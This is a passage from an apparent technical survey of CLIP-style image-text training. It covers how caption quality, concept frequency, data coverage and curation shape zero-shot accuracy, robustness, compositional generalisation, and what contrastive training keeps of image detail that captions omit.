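Web captions were much less helpful than COCO's. Conceptual Captions (CC) contains 3.3 million web images with alt text that Google filtered for quality and edited to replace proper names with general terms. YFCC pairs photographs with whatever titles users posted on Flickr. When trained on 100,000 images, SimCLR scored 55.9% with CC and 55.5% with YFCC, while CLIP scored 53.1% and 34.7%. Santurkar and colleagues report that captions harmed transfer below roughly 50,000 images on COCO, 200,000 on CC and 500,000 on YFCC. The thresholds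 for CC and YFCC seem to be somewhat lower, since CLIP already led by 57.0% to 55.3% with 200,000 CC images and by 58.8% to 55.4% with 500,000 YFCC images.

Beyond these dataset sizes, CLIP kept improving, while extra images barely helped SimCLR. Santurkar and colleagues concluded that a caption can help more than any number of additional images.

### Which captions help

To see why the three datasets differed, the researchers used BLIP, a model trained on images and text, to score how well each caption matched its image. COCO's captions scored highest and YFCC's lowest. Transfer accuracy followed the same order, and one COCO pair was about as useful for training as two CC pairs or five YFCC pairs. YFCC's photographs come from Flickr, where titles usually add context instead of describing the scene, because people seldom restate what anyone can see in a photograph they post.

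The datasets also contain different photographs, which could have explained the gap. The team therefore kept 100,000 YFCC images and replaced their titles with captions that BLIP wrote. CLIP's transfer accuracy rose from 34.7% to 54.8%, almost level with SimCLR. With five such captions per image it reached 58.8%. The photographs had been adequate all along. (BLIP had learned from a far larger collection of pairs, so its captions also brought in knowledge from outside the 100,000 images. Later work on recaptioning has the same complication.)

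Captions vary in the words they use and the details they mention, and this variation affects how well CLIP transfers. One caption may call a vehicle a "duffel van" and another a "car", or one may mention the street and another the brick wall. Santurkar and colleagues controlled this variation by building artificial captions from COCO's object labels. When the captions named every object and always used the same term for it, CLIP's transfer accuracy was 59.2%. Naming only a random subset of the objects lowered it to 57.7%, and also choosing random synonyms lowered it to 56.6%. Sampling from five of these incomplete, inconsistent captions per image raised it to 58.9%.

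A single complete list of objects was thus better than a single human caption, which gave 57.5%. But five human captions per picture gave 61.3%, more than any of the artificial captions. People evidently mention things that improve the features and that object labels leave out, but a model has trouble learning these from one caption per picture. The earlier argument about averages suggests that this is because the more the wording varies, the more captions a model needs to find what they share.

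Results with paraphrased captions support this reading. The team had a language model, GPT-J, rewrite captions without seeing the images, so the rewrites could not add facts about a particular picture. With five paraphrases per image, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 58.9% on COCO and from 57.0% to 58.8% on 200,000 images from CC.

Results on small datasets also depend on the training method. *CLIP-Lite* (2021) compares linear probes on ImageNet after training on COCO's 118,000 images. CLIP scored 33.2% and MoCo, an image-only method, scored 46.5%. Santurkar and colleagues found the opposite order. But CLIP-Lite, which learned from captions of the same images with a different objective, reached 55.3%, so the captions contained useful information that standard CLIP did not extract from so few pairs. CLIP may have done better in the matched study partly because that study used stronger image alterations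 and careful tuning.

### Image-only training on billions of pictures

The claim that captions can be worth any number of images was based on training sets of up to two million images. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with two billion. They trained CLIP on image–caption pairs from Meta's MetaCLIP collection and trained image-only models on the same images with DINOv2's method. The encoders had one to seven billion parameters. They tested each encoder by freezing it, connecting it to a language model, tuning the language model to answer questions about images, and averaging the results over 16 benchmarks.

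At two billion parameters, CLIP scored 53.0% and the image-only model 50.8%. CLIP largely stopped improving at about three billion parameters, while the image-only models kept improving and overtook it at five billion. The largest image-only model, trained on eight billion examples, scored 86.5% with a linear probe on ImageNet. The best released MetaCLIP model, which was smaller but trained on 12.8 billion examples, scored about the same, at 86.4%. Captions seem to help most when data or model size is limited, and with enough of both, an encoder can learn similar features without them.

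Among the smaller models, CLIP's lead came from questions about charts and writing, where it scored 36.1% and the image-only model scored 26.8%. Fan and colleagues found that this skill can be learned without captions. They trained the image-only model on just the 1.3% of images that showed charts, tables or documents, repeating them to keep the number of examples the same, and its score rose to 40.4%. Web pictures are full of signs, labels and headings, and a photograph of a product may show the product's name. "Image-only" training therefore includes some language, and a model can learn a good deal about written language from it.

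MetaCLIP selects and balances its images by their captions. Fan and colleagues removed the captions from training but kept the images chosen this way. Their experiment therefore isolates the effect of captions in the loss, not their total effect, which includes their influence on image selection.

Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) also selected data without captions in *DINOv3*. Their model has 6.7 billion parameters and learned mainly from public Instagram images, which they grouped by visual similarity and sampled evenly. A linear probe reached 88.4% on ImageNet, compared with 89.1% for SigLIP 2 and 89.3% for Perception Encoder, both of which learned from captions. On iNaturalist 2021, a collection of plant and animal species, DINOv3 scored 89.8% and Perception Encoder 87.0%. DINOv3 was far better at recognising individual landmarks, scoring 60.7% on a difficult set of Oxford buildings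 compared with Perception Encoder's 32.7%, as one would expect if training on captions weakens detail that captions omit.

People still guided the choice of DINOv3's training images. The team added pictures that resembled those in selected benchmark datasets, and one training batch in ten consisted entirely of ImageNet photographs. In a shorter run, a model trained on this mixture scored 87.2% on ImageNet, while one trained on unselected images scored 84.8%. On iNaturalist 2021 the scores were 87.0% and 70.1%. The mixture had no labels, but ImageNet's makers had gathered its photographs class by class, so their choice of classes affected which kinds of images appeared most often in DINOv3's training.

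None of these models can classify images from class names after image-only training alone. Fan and colleagues call this the main limitation of their approach. Their question-answering tests worked because the language model was trained further on images paired with text. Siméoni and colleagues trained a text encoder for DINOv3 on captioned images, much as Jose and colleagues had done for DINOv2.

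### Whether vision and language converge without pairs

If image-only features fit a language model so well, the vision and language models may have learned similar representations separately. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes that this happens in general because images and texts are both products of the same world. As vision and language models improve, the similarities they represent between things should increasingly match. For example, a vision model might place wolves near dogs and a language model might place "wolf" near "dog", even if the two were never trained together.

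Fan and colleagues applied the hypothesis's measure of agreement to their models. They gave images from Wikipedia to the vision models and the matching captions to two Llama 3.1 language models, then compared the similarities among the image representations with those among the caption representations. Agreement was higher for a model trained on MetaCLIP's images than for the original DINOv2. It rose slightly as the vision model grew from one to seven billion parameters, and more clearly as the number of training examples grew from two to eight billion. The vision and language models were not trained together, so this is evidence for some convergence. But MetaCLIP's images contain a lot of writing and were selected by their captions. Either fact could raise agreement for reasons that have little to do with the shared world.

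In LIFT, embeddings from ordinary language models made poor targets for an image encoder until fine-tuning brought the embeddings of texts with similar meanings closer together. They should have made good targets if those models already arranged texts as a vision model arranges pictures, so the result suggests that agreement is also harder to use than the hypothesis implies. The information may have been somewhere in those models, but not in the single vector that LIFT used.

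Agreement about similarity would not by itself supply names. A vision model can group all otterhounds together without connecting that group to the word "otterhound". If two sets of embeddings had exactly the same pattern of similarities, and the pattern had no symmetries, someone could in principle match them without any paired examples. Real models agree only partly, and all the zero-shot classifiers described here used captioned images or named labels to make the connection.

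Connecting image features to language takes far fewer image–caption pairs than CLIP used if good image features already exist. In a preliminary test, Jose and colleagues joined the frozen DINOv2 encoder to a pretrained text encoder using CC12M, a public set of about 12 million captioned web images. The combined model reached 70.0% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. CLIP scored higher with 400 million pairs, but it also had to learn its image features and its language from those pairs.

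## The view that coverage of the training data does most of the work

According to the coverage explanation, CLIP does well on concepts that its training pairs show and name often, so the contents of the data explain more of its zero-shot performance than the form of supervision does. On this view, the term "zero-shot" makes CLIP sound more capable than it is, because a model trained on 5,000 captioned pictures of otterhounds still counts as zero-shot when it has to recognise an otterhound.

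This view holds that accuracy on a concept depends on how many training pairs cover it. Its stronger claim is that models trained on the same images perform about equally well whether they learn from captions, class labels or images alone.

### Concept frequency

OpenAI never released CLIP's training data, so researchers test the coverage explanation on models trained on open collections. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) names the LAION family as the most common substitute. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied ten CLIP models trained on four collections, ranging from 3 million pairs to the 400 million in LAION-400M. They took 4,029 concepts, such as ImageNet's class names and the nouns in COCO's captions, from 27 test datasets. For each concept, they counted the training pairs in which the caption contained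 the word and an automatic tagging model detected the concept in the image.

Average accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of this count:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} n$$

Here $n$ is the number of matching pairs, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and task. Increasing $n$ from 100 to 1,000 brings the same gain, $b$, as increasing it from one million to ten million, although the first step takes 900 extra pairs and the second takes nine million. Udandarao and colleagues describe this as needing exponentially more data for linear improvement. More than two thirds of the concepts were very rare relative to the size of the datasets.

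Models might do well on common concepts only because a large training set is likely to contain near-copies of the test images. To test this, the team removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test sets from a 200-million-pair version of LAION. Accuracy fell considerably, but the straight-line trend remained. The trend also appeared in models trained on 30 million artificial images and captions with a very different mix of concepts.

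These controls don't settle whether frequency causes the differences, because rare concepts may also be harder to classify. A model has to distinguish a wormsnake, one of the rarest concepts in the study, from other snakes, while a common concept such as "dog" covers a broad category. The published trends also average many concepts at each frequency, which hides how much individual concepts vary.

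Changing how often concepts appear in the training data and retraining is a better test of cause. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) describes DynamiCS, a method that shows a model rare concepts more often during training. A model trained this way on LAION-400M, with half as many training examples as a comparison model, scored higher on ImageNet's rarer classes and almost as high on the common ones. Frequency itself therefore seems to affect performance.

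The supervision-by-modality explanation also predicts such an effect. In the earlier example, one caption in a hundred mentioned a dog, and learning to recognise dogs lowered the loss by 4.6 per dog photograph, or 0.046 averaged over all photographs. For a concept in one caption in a million, perfect recognition would lower the loss by at most 10.4 per photograph of that concept, or about 0.00001 averaged over all photographs. The average reduction is more than 4,000 times larger for dogs, so a network with limited capacity gains far more from learning about them. A link between frequency and accuracy is therefore not evidence against mutual labelling.

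Two of OpenAI's original tests illustrate why the training data has to both show a concept and name it. CLIP's training captions must have mentioned digits very often, but the images included almost nothing like the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard test set. CLIP scored 88% on MNIST, less than a simple linear classifier trained on raw pixels. The other test, Country211, measures how well a model identifies where a photograph was taken. About a fifth of its test images were also in CLIP's training data, but this overlap raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Radford and colleagues suggest this is because the accompanying texts often didn't mention the place.

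### Rare concepts

To test the rare end directly, Udandarao and colleagues built a dataset called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the least frequent concepts, including eggnog and the tropical kingbird. It has 130,000 images, which the team checked by hand. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points. Among the larger models, however, each additional point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 additional points on the rare concepts, so the gap was narrowing. (The models also differed in their training data, so size may not be the only reason.)

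CLIP also depends less on class frequency than classifiers trained with labels do. In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured the correlation between accuracy on each ImageNet class and the number of training examples for that class. The correlation was weaker for CLIP, and it weakened further as the data grew.

This is partly because each batch is a new classification task. A batch of 1,024 pairs from a collection of captioned ImageNet photographs contains only about 600 of the 1,000 classes, so a rare class does not compete with every common class at every step, as it would in an ordinary classifier. When Wen and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier with a random subset of the classes at each step, its bias towards common classes fell to about the level of a CLIP model trained on class names in templates.

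This supports the supervision-by-modality explanation's claim that matching images to captions works as a long series of classification tasks. But a classifier trained without captions also benefited, so the benefit comes from how training sets up the tasks rather than from language. Captions helped too, since CLIP models trained on more informative text were more accurate and less dependent on class frequency.

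### Robustness to distribution shift

Much of the case for coverage comes from robustness, a classifier's ability to stay accurate when the test images differ from ImageNet's. Radford and colleagues used seven such test sets, including sketches, artistic renditions and household objects in unusual positions. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet made five times as many mistakes on them as on ImageNet itself. CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on these test sets by up to 75%.

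Models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on the other test sets as well, so researchers compare a model with what its ImageNet accuracy would predict. For a model $f$, effective robustness is

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

where $\beta$ is the trend among models trained on ImageNet. If such models typically score 14% on sketches when they score 68% on ImageNet, a model with the same ImageNet score and 45% on sketches has an effective robustness of 31 points.

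CLIP's advantage mostly disappeared when Radford and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to its image embeddings using ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under the distribution shifts fell slightly. The image encoder had not changed, so its features alone do not guarantee robustness. The new class vectors evidently relied on patterns that hold only in ImageNet's photographs, whereas the vectors from text prompts came from training on a much wider range of pictures.

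Radford and colleagues could not tell whether CLIP's robustness came from language or from the wider range of its training data. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the possible causes. They built ImageNet-Captions, a collection of 463,622 photographs that Mehta and Harchaoui later used to test prompts. Fang and colleagues could then train one model on the captions and another on the class labels, using the same images and the same type of image encoder.

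On most of the shifted test sets, the two kinds of model followed the same trend, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness, and changing the prompts didn't help. Image-only contrastive methods trained on ImageNet had little or no effective robustness. Earlier work had already found that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness. These results left the choice of training images as the main cause.

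Fang and colleagues then nearly matched CLIP without training a text encoder, using a more varied collection of 15 million Flickr photographs from YFCC100M. They first trained an image encoder with SimCLR on the photographs alone. Then they searched the titles and descriptions for ImageNet class names, kept the 1.7 million photographs with exactly one match, and used the matching class as an ordinary label. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet, compared with 37.9% for CLIP, and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 19.9% for CLIP.

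The result is strong evidence that the choice of training images matters more for robustness than the contrastive loss or a text encoder. It is weaker evidence against text as supervision, because the classifier's labels still came from text people had written beside their photographs. The classifier could also recognise only the classes in its label list. For Fang and colleagues, language helps indirectly, because captions make it possible to train on varied images that nobody has sorted into classes.

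The text had a large effect on accuracy, which is distinct from robustness. With the same ImageNet-Captions photographs and the same contrastive loss, CLIP scored 31.5% on ImageNet when it learned from the full Flickr text and 50.5% when it learned from class names in templates. The ordinary classifier scored 48.7%. The stronger coverage claim therefore fails for accuracy in this experiment, because changing the quality of the labels on the same images changed the result by 19 points.

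Similarly, *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) reports that CLIP and the image-only method DINO were about equally robust after training on the same images, but that CLIP was better at fine-grained recognition.

### Removing pictures that resemble the test

If the choice of images explains robustness, CLIP may simply have trained on pictures much like those in the tests. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found some support for this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, which compared images by the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings. On ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white drawings, a CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 35% of the sketches that had no close counterpart in the training data and up to 69% of those that had a duplicate there.

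To test whether such images were responsible, they removed them and retrained the model. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that one. This removed 8.3 million of about 200 million pairs and left a training set no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet's.

Retraining without near-copies of the test images lowered accuracy on the sketches only from 50.2% to 44.8%. The retrained model scored 68.3% on ImageNet, and a model trained on ImageNet alone with that score would be expected to reach about 14% on the sketches. Near-copies therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's robustness. When the team removed close matches for six test sets at once, accuracy on artistic renditions fell from 72.9% to 67.9%, and accuracy on the four sets of ordinary photographs changed by little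 more than a percentage point.

But deleting the sketches that resembled test images left many other drawings in the data. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues trained a classifier to separate natural photographs from renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics. They used it to find more than 11 million renditions in the dataset that the 2023 study had pruned for all six test sets. They then trained new CLIP models on 57 million image–text pairs each and tested them on the benchmarks with images in the wrong style removed.

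| Training images (57 million pairs) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random selection from LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when it was trained without them. The captions of the natural photographs still contained words such as "dog", but names learned from photographs carried over poorly to drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that CLIP's apparent ability to generalise to new styles comes largely from training on those styles. Its accuracy of 17.8% is still far above chance, and models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on drawings, so some of what they learned did transfer.

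Together, the two experiments support a broad version of the coverage explanation. CLIP needs many training images of the same general kind as the test images, but not close matches to them.

### What data curation shows

Developers have also changed the data while keeping CLIP's method fixed. *DataComp* (2023) describes a benchmark in which participants select training data from 12.8 billion image–text pairs from the web and then run the same training code. A ViT-L/14 model trained on its best baseline dataset reached 79.2% accuracy on ImageNet. That is 3.7 points more than OpenAI's ViT-L/14 achieved with the same training procedure and computation, before its extra pass at higher resolution. Better data alone can therefore raise accuracy about as much as averaging 80 prompt templates did for the original CLIP.

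Experiments with MetaCLIP, Meta's reconstruction of CLIP's query balancing, similarly showed that balanced data gives better results than unbalanced data, according to *Summer-22B* (2026), a report on building video datasets. DynamiCS applies much the same idea during training, and its gains on rare classes suggest that balancing still helps after data collection.

Curation can improve supervision as well as coverage, though. LAION-400M, for example, includes only pairs whose image and text had a CLIP similarity of at least 0.3. Such a filter changes which concepts appear in the data, but it also removes captions that have little to do with their images. Under the supervision-by-modality explanation, removing them cleans the labels. An improvement from filtering therefore fits both explanations, while an improvement from balancing alone is clearer evidence for coverage.

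### New combinations of known concepts

No dataset can cover every combination of concepts. With 20,000 concepts, there are about 200 million pairs and far more groups of three. If CLIP learned each concept separately and could combine them, it would not need examples of every combination.

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested this with photographs and captions from Flickr and COCO. They selected test items whose objects had each appeared in training but never all together. Given a caption, CLIP ranked the right photograph in its top ten about as often for new combinations as for familiar ones. It was only slightly worse at finding the right caption for a photograph when the combination was new.

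How well CLIP did on a new combination depended on the frequency $f(o)$ of each object $o$. The team averaged the frequencies of the $n$ objects with a geometric mean:

$$f_{\text{avg}} = \big(f(o_1)\, f(o_2) \cdots f(o_n)\big)^{1/n}$$

If one object appears in a million training pairs and another in 100, their geometric mean is 10,000, while the ordinary average is about 500,000. A rare object therefore sharply lowers the prediction, even when the other objects are very common. The results partly support both explanations, because CLIP could handle combinations outside its training data, but only if the data covered the individual objects well.

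The test for novelty was not strict. Wiedemer and colleagues counted an object as present in an image–caption pair only if the image showed it and the caption named it. A photograph of a dog beside a piano, captioned "our dog", would not count as an example of the combination, even though the image encoder had trained on an image of both. When a combination had three or more objects, the model may also have trained on some pairs of those objects.

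In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) reached a less favourable result. They measured how strongly two words were associated in LAION-400M's captions by their pointwise mutual information, which corrects for one word being rare. They then generated 200,000 images, each showing an ImageNet class with another object, and asked CLIP to identify the class. Accuracy was 14 points lower on the 5% of images with the most weakly associated pairs than on the 5% with the most strongly associated pairs. This gap was only slightly smaller in larger models, at 14.8 points for the smallest and 13.4 for the largest.

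The image generator might have drawn unusual combinations badly, so Qu and Xie also pasted small pictures of other objects onto real ImageNet photographs. The gap was still 10 points. Further training on pasted images reduced the gap to 1 point on new pasted images but made almost no difference on the generated ones.

The two studies set different tasks, so they disagree less than it seems. In the Flickr and COCO searches, the text describes the scene and usually mentions several of its objects. In Qu and Xie's test, the image contains an object that the correct prompt does not mention, and this object can make another class seem more likely. If a model has learned from captions that brooms rarely occur beside some object, it has statistical evidence that an unclear shape next to that object is not a broom. CLIP may be able to combine concepts named in a text and still rely on familiar context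 to identify one of them.

### Where the two explanations part

The supervision-by-modality explanation is strongest for classes that the captions never named. In the ImageNet-21K experiment by Zhou and colleagues, CLIP scored 26.5% on 1,000 classes that they had removed from training. If accuracy depended only on the number of pairs for each class, CLIP would have scored no better than chance. A defender of coverage can answer that the remaining data included close relatives of many of the missing classes, and that 26.5% is far below CLIP's accuracy when its data includes them. Both points are reasonable, so the dispute is about how much CLIP learns beyond what its pairs cover, and whether the form of supervision increases that amount.

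Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, came closest to testing this. They controlled which classes appeared in which styles in CLIP's training data. Every model trained on natural photographs of all the classes. They then tested the models on sketches of selected classes, and only the last model in the table had trained on sketches of those classes.

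| Added to the natural photographs | Accuracy on the tested sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Other styles, such as clip art and paintings | 30.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of other classes among the possible answers | 28.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of classes not among the possible answers | 36.9% |
| Other styles, and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

Training on images in other styles improved accuracy on sketches even when the training data contained no sketches, so CLIP could partly recognize a class in a style in which it had never seen that class. Adding sketches of some of the possible answers slightly reduced accuracy, perhaps because the model learned that a sketch must belong to one of those classes. Adding sketches of unrelated classes instead avoided this problem and closed nearly half of the gap between the model trained with other styles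 alone and the model trained on the tested combinations of class and style.

CLIP clearly failed on very crude line drawings from the game *Quick, Draw!* unless it had trained on drawings of the same classes. It identified 50.7% of the drawings with that training but only 1.7% without it. Removing style words such as "quickdraw" from the captions did not help. The image encoder seemed to process these drawings through largely separate internal steps, so training on photographs of a class did little to help it recognize drawings of that class.

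Kempf and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers, which became more robust as the range of styles grew but consistently did worse than CLIP. CLIP's advantage favours the supervision explanation and conflicts with Fang and colleagues' finding that captions made no difference to robustness. Kempf and colleagues suggest that richer captions may explain the advantage. However, the drawings had only template captions, so any such benefit would have to come from the captions of the photographs.

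A decisive experiment would combine this design with the controls of the other studies, on tens of millions of image-caption pairs. Researchers would sort a fixed set of images by class and style, then remove chosen combinations, such as sketches of dogs, while keeping photographs of dogs and sketches of other things. In another version, they would keep the dog sketches but delete the word "dog" from their captions. They would train CLIP and an ordinary classifier on each version, extracting the classifier's labels from the same captions, and test both models on the chosen combinations.

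If coverage accounts for most of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy, the two models should lose about the same amount of accuracy when a combination is removed from the training data, and regain it at about the same rate as examples are added back. If mutual labelling also contributes, CLIP should remain more accurate on the missing combinations, and its advantage should shrink when its captions contain only class names. Deleting only the word "dog" would show how much the unnamed sketches still help. Kempf and colleagues suggest building a dataset of this size by sorting LAION by style, with the natural photographs from the 2024 study as a base, but they lacked the computing power to run the experiment. Their own training sets had between about 0.5 and 10 million examples.

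## What training does with detail that captions leave out

Most captions on the web leave out most of what their pictures show. Deleting the word "dog" from the captions of dog sketches would imitate this under controlled conditions. CLIP's loss depends only on which images and texts go together, so these omissions affect what the image encoder is trained to represent. Shared information is what an image and its caption both reveal, and image-only information is what only the image reveals.

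### Why people leave things out

Reporting bias is the habit of not stating the obvious. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) connects it to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the occasion needs and no more. Most bananas are yellow, so the phrase "yellow banana" adds almost no information, while "green banana" is worth writing. *Is BERT Blind?* (2023) reports a search of 2.33 billion English captions from LAION for colour words before nouns. The most common colour before "banana" was green, and the most common before "swan" was black.

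Even if captions of bananas leave out the word "yellow", CLIP can learn it from captions about taxis, because the colour looks much the same on both. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) set colour aside for this reason in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* and concentrate on positions, numbers, negations and references to what happens before or after the scene. These are harder to learn from other captions, since a scene before a game looks nothing like a scene before an exam.

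Grice's principles suggest why people avoid such details. "A cat left of a dog" implies that the arrangement matters, and leaves open whose left the writer means, so most people would write "a cat and a dog". Writing "six cats" instead of "a group of cats" requires counting, and few readers want the number. "There are no parrots" would be a strange caption unless someone expected parrots.

People also leave whole objects out of captions. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (2015) compares COCO's captions with separate labels for the objects in each photograph. Captions mentioned the kind of object they omitted most about half as often as it appeared in the photographs.

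To test whether habit was responsible, Kamath and colleagues asked people to caption the same 100 COCO photographs under different instructions. Under COCO's original instructions, 2% of captions contained a negation and 2% referred to an earlier or later event. When the instructions asked for these details, 52% contained a negation and 44% referred to such an event. COCO's instructions tell people not to describe the past or future, which exaggerates the second increase. Asking only for longer captions mostly produced more of what people already mentioned.

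### What contrastive training recovers

In *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2023), Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues treat an image and its text as products of hidden factors. An object's shape might affect both, while the background colour affects only the image and the choice of phrase only the text. They prove that contrastive training recovers the factors that image and text reliably share. Each encoder's output is an invertible function of those factors as a group, so it encodes all of them and nothing else.

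The proof uses the form that the loss approaches, under certain settings, as the number of mismatched examples grows without limit:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - g(t) \rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(f(x)) + H(g(t))\big)$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are the encoders for image $x$ and text $t$. The first term is the average distance between the two embeddings of a true pair. $H$ is entropy, which is higher when the embeddings are spread more evenly. At the minimum, the two embeddings of every true pair coincide. Suppose two photographs differ only in background colour, which no text mentions. The same text could accompany either, so both photographs must have that text's embedding, and their embeddings can't encode the background colour.

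The theorem assumes that the factors vary continuously and that the embedding has exactly as many entries as there are shared factors. Daunhawer and colleagues relaxed both conditions in a test with computer-drawn scenes and short descriptions. The descriptions always stated an object's shape and position, and gave its colour approximately. They never mentioned the object's rotation, the spotlight's position or the background colour. The image encoder captured shape and position well once the embedding had about four entries. It mostly discarded the three unmentioned details, however large the embedding was.

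Two results did not match the theorem. When the embedding had more entries than it needed, the image encoder also captured the object's colour, although the descriptions matched it only loosely. The text encoder kept some information about phrasing, which the image does not reveal at all, so the loss does not always remove what only one modality contains. From the text embedding, a classifier could identify which of five types of phrase the description used with 48% to 80% accuracy, compared with about 20% for guessing. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute the remaining phrasing information to phrasing being a discrete choice, which breaks the theorem's assumption of continuous factors.

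In *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to captions that omit some details and get others wrong, such as "a red cat" for a black one. With the same simplified loss, the embeddings leave out both kinds of detail. They point out that this can be useful when captions omit a property that changes between training and use, such as drawing style, because embeddings without it should be more stable. They also warn that the simplified loss and the real contrastive loss need not have the same minimum.

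### Whether the loss erases the rest

Liang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Factorized Contrastive Learning*, state the problem in terms of a particular label $c$. They split what an image and its caption together reveal about the label into three parts:

$$I(x,t;c) = \underbrace{S}_{\text{shared}} + \underbrace{I(x;c \mid t)}_{\text{image-only}} + \underbrace{I(t;c \mid x)}_{\text{text-only}}$$

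$I$ is mutual information, and the bar means "once this is known". The image-only part therefore measures much the same thing as residual dependence, on a different scale. Liang and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the two embeddings of an optimally trained model together contain exactly $S$ of information about the label. The lowest achievable error rate with these embeddings is at most $1 - e^{S - H(c)}$, where $H(c)$ is the initial uncertainty about the label. For two equally common classes and $S = 0$, this limit is 50%, the same as guessing.

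The proof requires each embedding to contain as much information as possible about the other modality, which is roughly what contrastive training optimizes for. It also requires the image embedding $z_x$ to contain no information about the label beyond what is in the caption, or $I(z_x; c \mid t) = 0$. This second condition comes from *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* (2020), which assumes that the encoders are minimal, keeping only the information necessary for the matching task. For image-only information, assuming minimal encoders is close to assuming the conclusion.

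An encoder can meet the first condition without meeting the second. One that preserved the entire image would keep all the image's information about the caption but erase nothing. The conditions can even conflict. Suppose half the captions in the earlier example of red and blue cars mention the colour. To be as informative as possible about the captions, the image embedding must encode colour, and it then does so even for cars captioned only "a car". So $I(z_x; c \mid t)$ is half of $\log 2$ instead of zero. Both conditions can hold in this example only if captions always mention the colour or never do.

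*Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning* (2022) argues that contrastive training produces approximately minimal representations in practice. Daunhawer and colleagues' results on drawn scenes mostly fit that claim, as do Liang and colleagues' synthetic tests, in which standard contrastive methods did worse as more of the relevant information was in only one modality. But in *Aligned, yet distinct*, Vo, Martínez-García and colleagues (2026) assume nearly the opposite, that the embeddings of frozen encoders, including CLIP's, preserve most of the relevant information in each input. They train small networks to split these embeddings into shared and private parts.

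CLIP's own loss permits either outcome. Its ideal score depends only on how much more often an image and a text occur together than chance would predict. Suppose captions never reveal a car's colour, directly or indirectly, and two photographs differ only in that colour. Every caption is then equally likely for both, so at the optimum their embeddings $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same similarity to every text embedding $y$:

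$$(x_1 - x_2) \cdot y = 0$$

The difference between the photographs' embeddings must be orthogonal to every text embedding. If the text embeddings span the whole space, that difference must be zero, so the image embeddings cannot encode the colour. Otherwise, they can still encode it in a direction orthogonal to all the text embeddings.

Suppose the embedding space has three dimensions, with the text "a car" at (1, 0, 0), "a dog" at (0, 1, 0), and every other text also having zero as its third entry. Photographs of red cars could be at (0.8, 0, 0.6) and photographs of blue cars at (0.8, 0, −0.6). Both have a similarity of 0.8 to "a car" and 0 to "a dog". The loss would be the same if all the car photographs were at (0.8, 0, 0.6). In the first arrangement, a linear probe could read the colour from the third entry, but no prompt could separate the red cars from the blue ones. Because the loss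 doesn't depend on whether the colour is kept, only probes of trained encoders can show whether they keep it in practice.

Image detail that is independent of everything in the caption may also be rarer in photographs than in drawn scenes. In simulations by Daunhawer and colleagues, the embeddings could not be used to predict a factor that was shared unreliably and varied independently of the others. When the reliably shared factors influenced it, the embeddings predicted 87% of its variation. Much of what captions omit is similarly related to something they mention. For example, a car's colour varies with its make, its age and whether it is a taxi.

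### Object bias

What captions leave out should also affect which details dominate an embedding. If captions nearly always name the main object but only sometimes its colour or material, an image encoder can match captions best by giving the object more weight. *Two Effects, One Trigger* calls this object bias and tests where it comes from. Earlier researchers had inferred it from CLIP's poor scores on attributes, but recognizing attributes might be harder than recognizing objects.

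The team therefore measured the bias directly. For each object $o$, they took the average similarity between embeddings of images that show it, $\text{sim}^+_o$, and subtracted the average similarity between images that show it and images that do not, $\text{sim}^-_o$. They did the same for each attribute $a$ and compared the averages:

$$\text{bias} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\underset{o}{\text{mean}}\big(\text{sim}^+_o - \text{sim}^-_o\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\underset{a}{\text{mean}}\big(\text{sim}^+_a - \text{sim}^-_a\big)$$

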